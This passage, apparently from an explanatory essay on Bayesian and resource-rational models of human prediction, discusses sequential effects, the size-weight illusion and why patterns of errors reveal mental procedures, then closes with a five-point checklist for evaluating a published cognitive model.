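*Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* reports a more demanding test, in which people repeatedly predicted whether A or B would come next. An A three places back usually made them more likely to predict another A if the two items after it were both A, but less likely if they were B and then A. Only one of the models compared reproduced this reversal. That model penalises precise beliefs and assumes that people keep a fading count of pairs of successive items. The sequence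 ABA contains an A followed by a B, which makes B seem more likely after the latest A. Adjusting a penalty can more easily produce a general shortfall in accuracy than a reversal like this.

Limits on thinking can explain why an estimate stops short of the right answer, but not so easily why it moves away from that answer. For example, when people lift a large box and a small box of equal weight, the small one feels heavier, although experience should lead them to expect the large one to be heavier.

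Fleig-Goldstein nevertheless argues that optimal models are useful largely because people depart from them. Two students who give the same right answer in an exam may both know the subject, but if they give the same unusual wrong answer, one has probably copied. Similarly, many mental procedures can produce good forecasts, so a match with the optimal model is weak evidence of which one people use. A particular pattern of errors is more informative because fewer procedures would produce it.

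The forecasts about pharaohs show that a bad fit can be useful, since the pattern of errors led to the survey about the length of reigns. Orr's prior crash is a reason for caution, however, because it disappears under a different family of priors.

### A checklist for a published model

1. **What did the researchers fix before seeing the forecasts?** A prior from records is good evidence only if they also chose the records, likelihood and response rule in advance. If several choices were reasonable, they should show the results for each.
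2. **What did they fit to the forecasts?** Every fitted part makes a match less surprising. If they fitted the prior, the model is descriptive, and the test is whether it predicts answers that they left out.
3. **Which rivals did they try?** These should include a simple rule that uses some knowledge of the topic, such as the one for life spans, and a Bayesian model with a different likelihood or response rule. A rule that ignores all prior knowledge is too easy to beat.
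4. **Did they test individuals?** Each person should answer at several elapsed values, and the researchers should report how many people the model fits.
5. **What result would have counted against the model?** In 2006, students who predicted more remaining years for old men than for young ones would have contradicted it. Orr's method finds a prior for almost any forecast later than the elapsed time, so a single forecast could hardly have done so.
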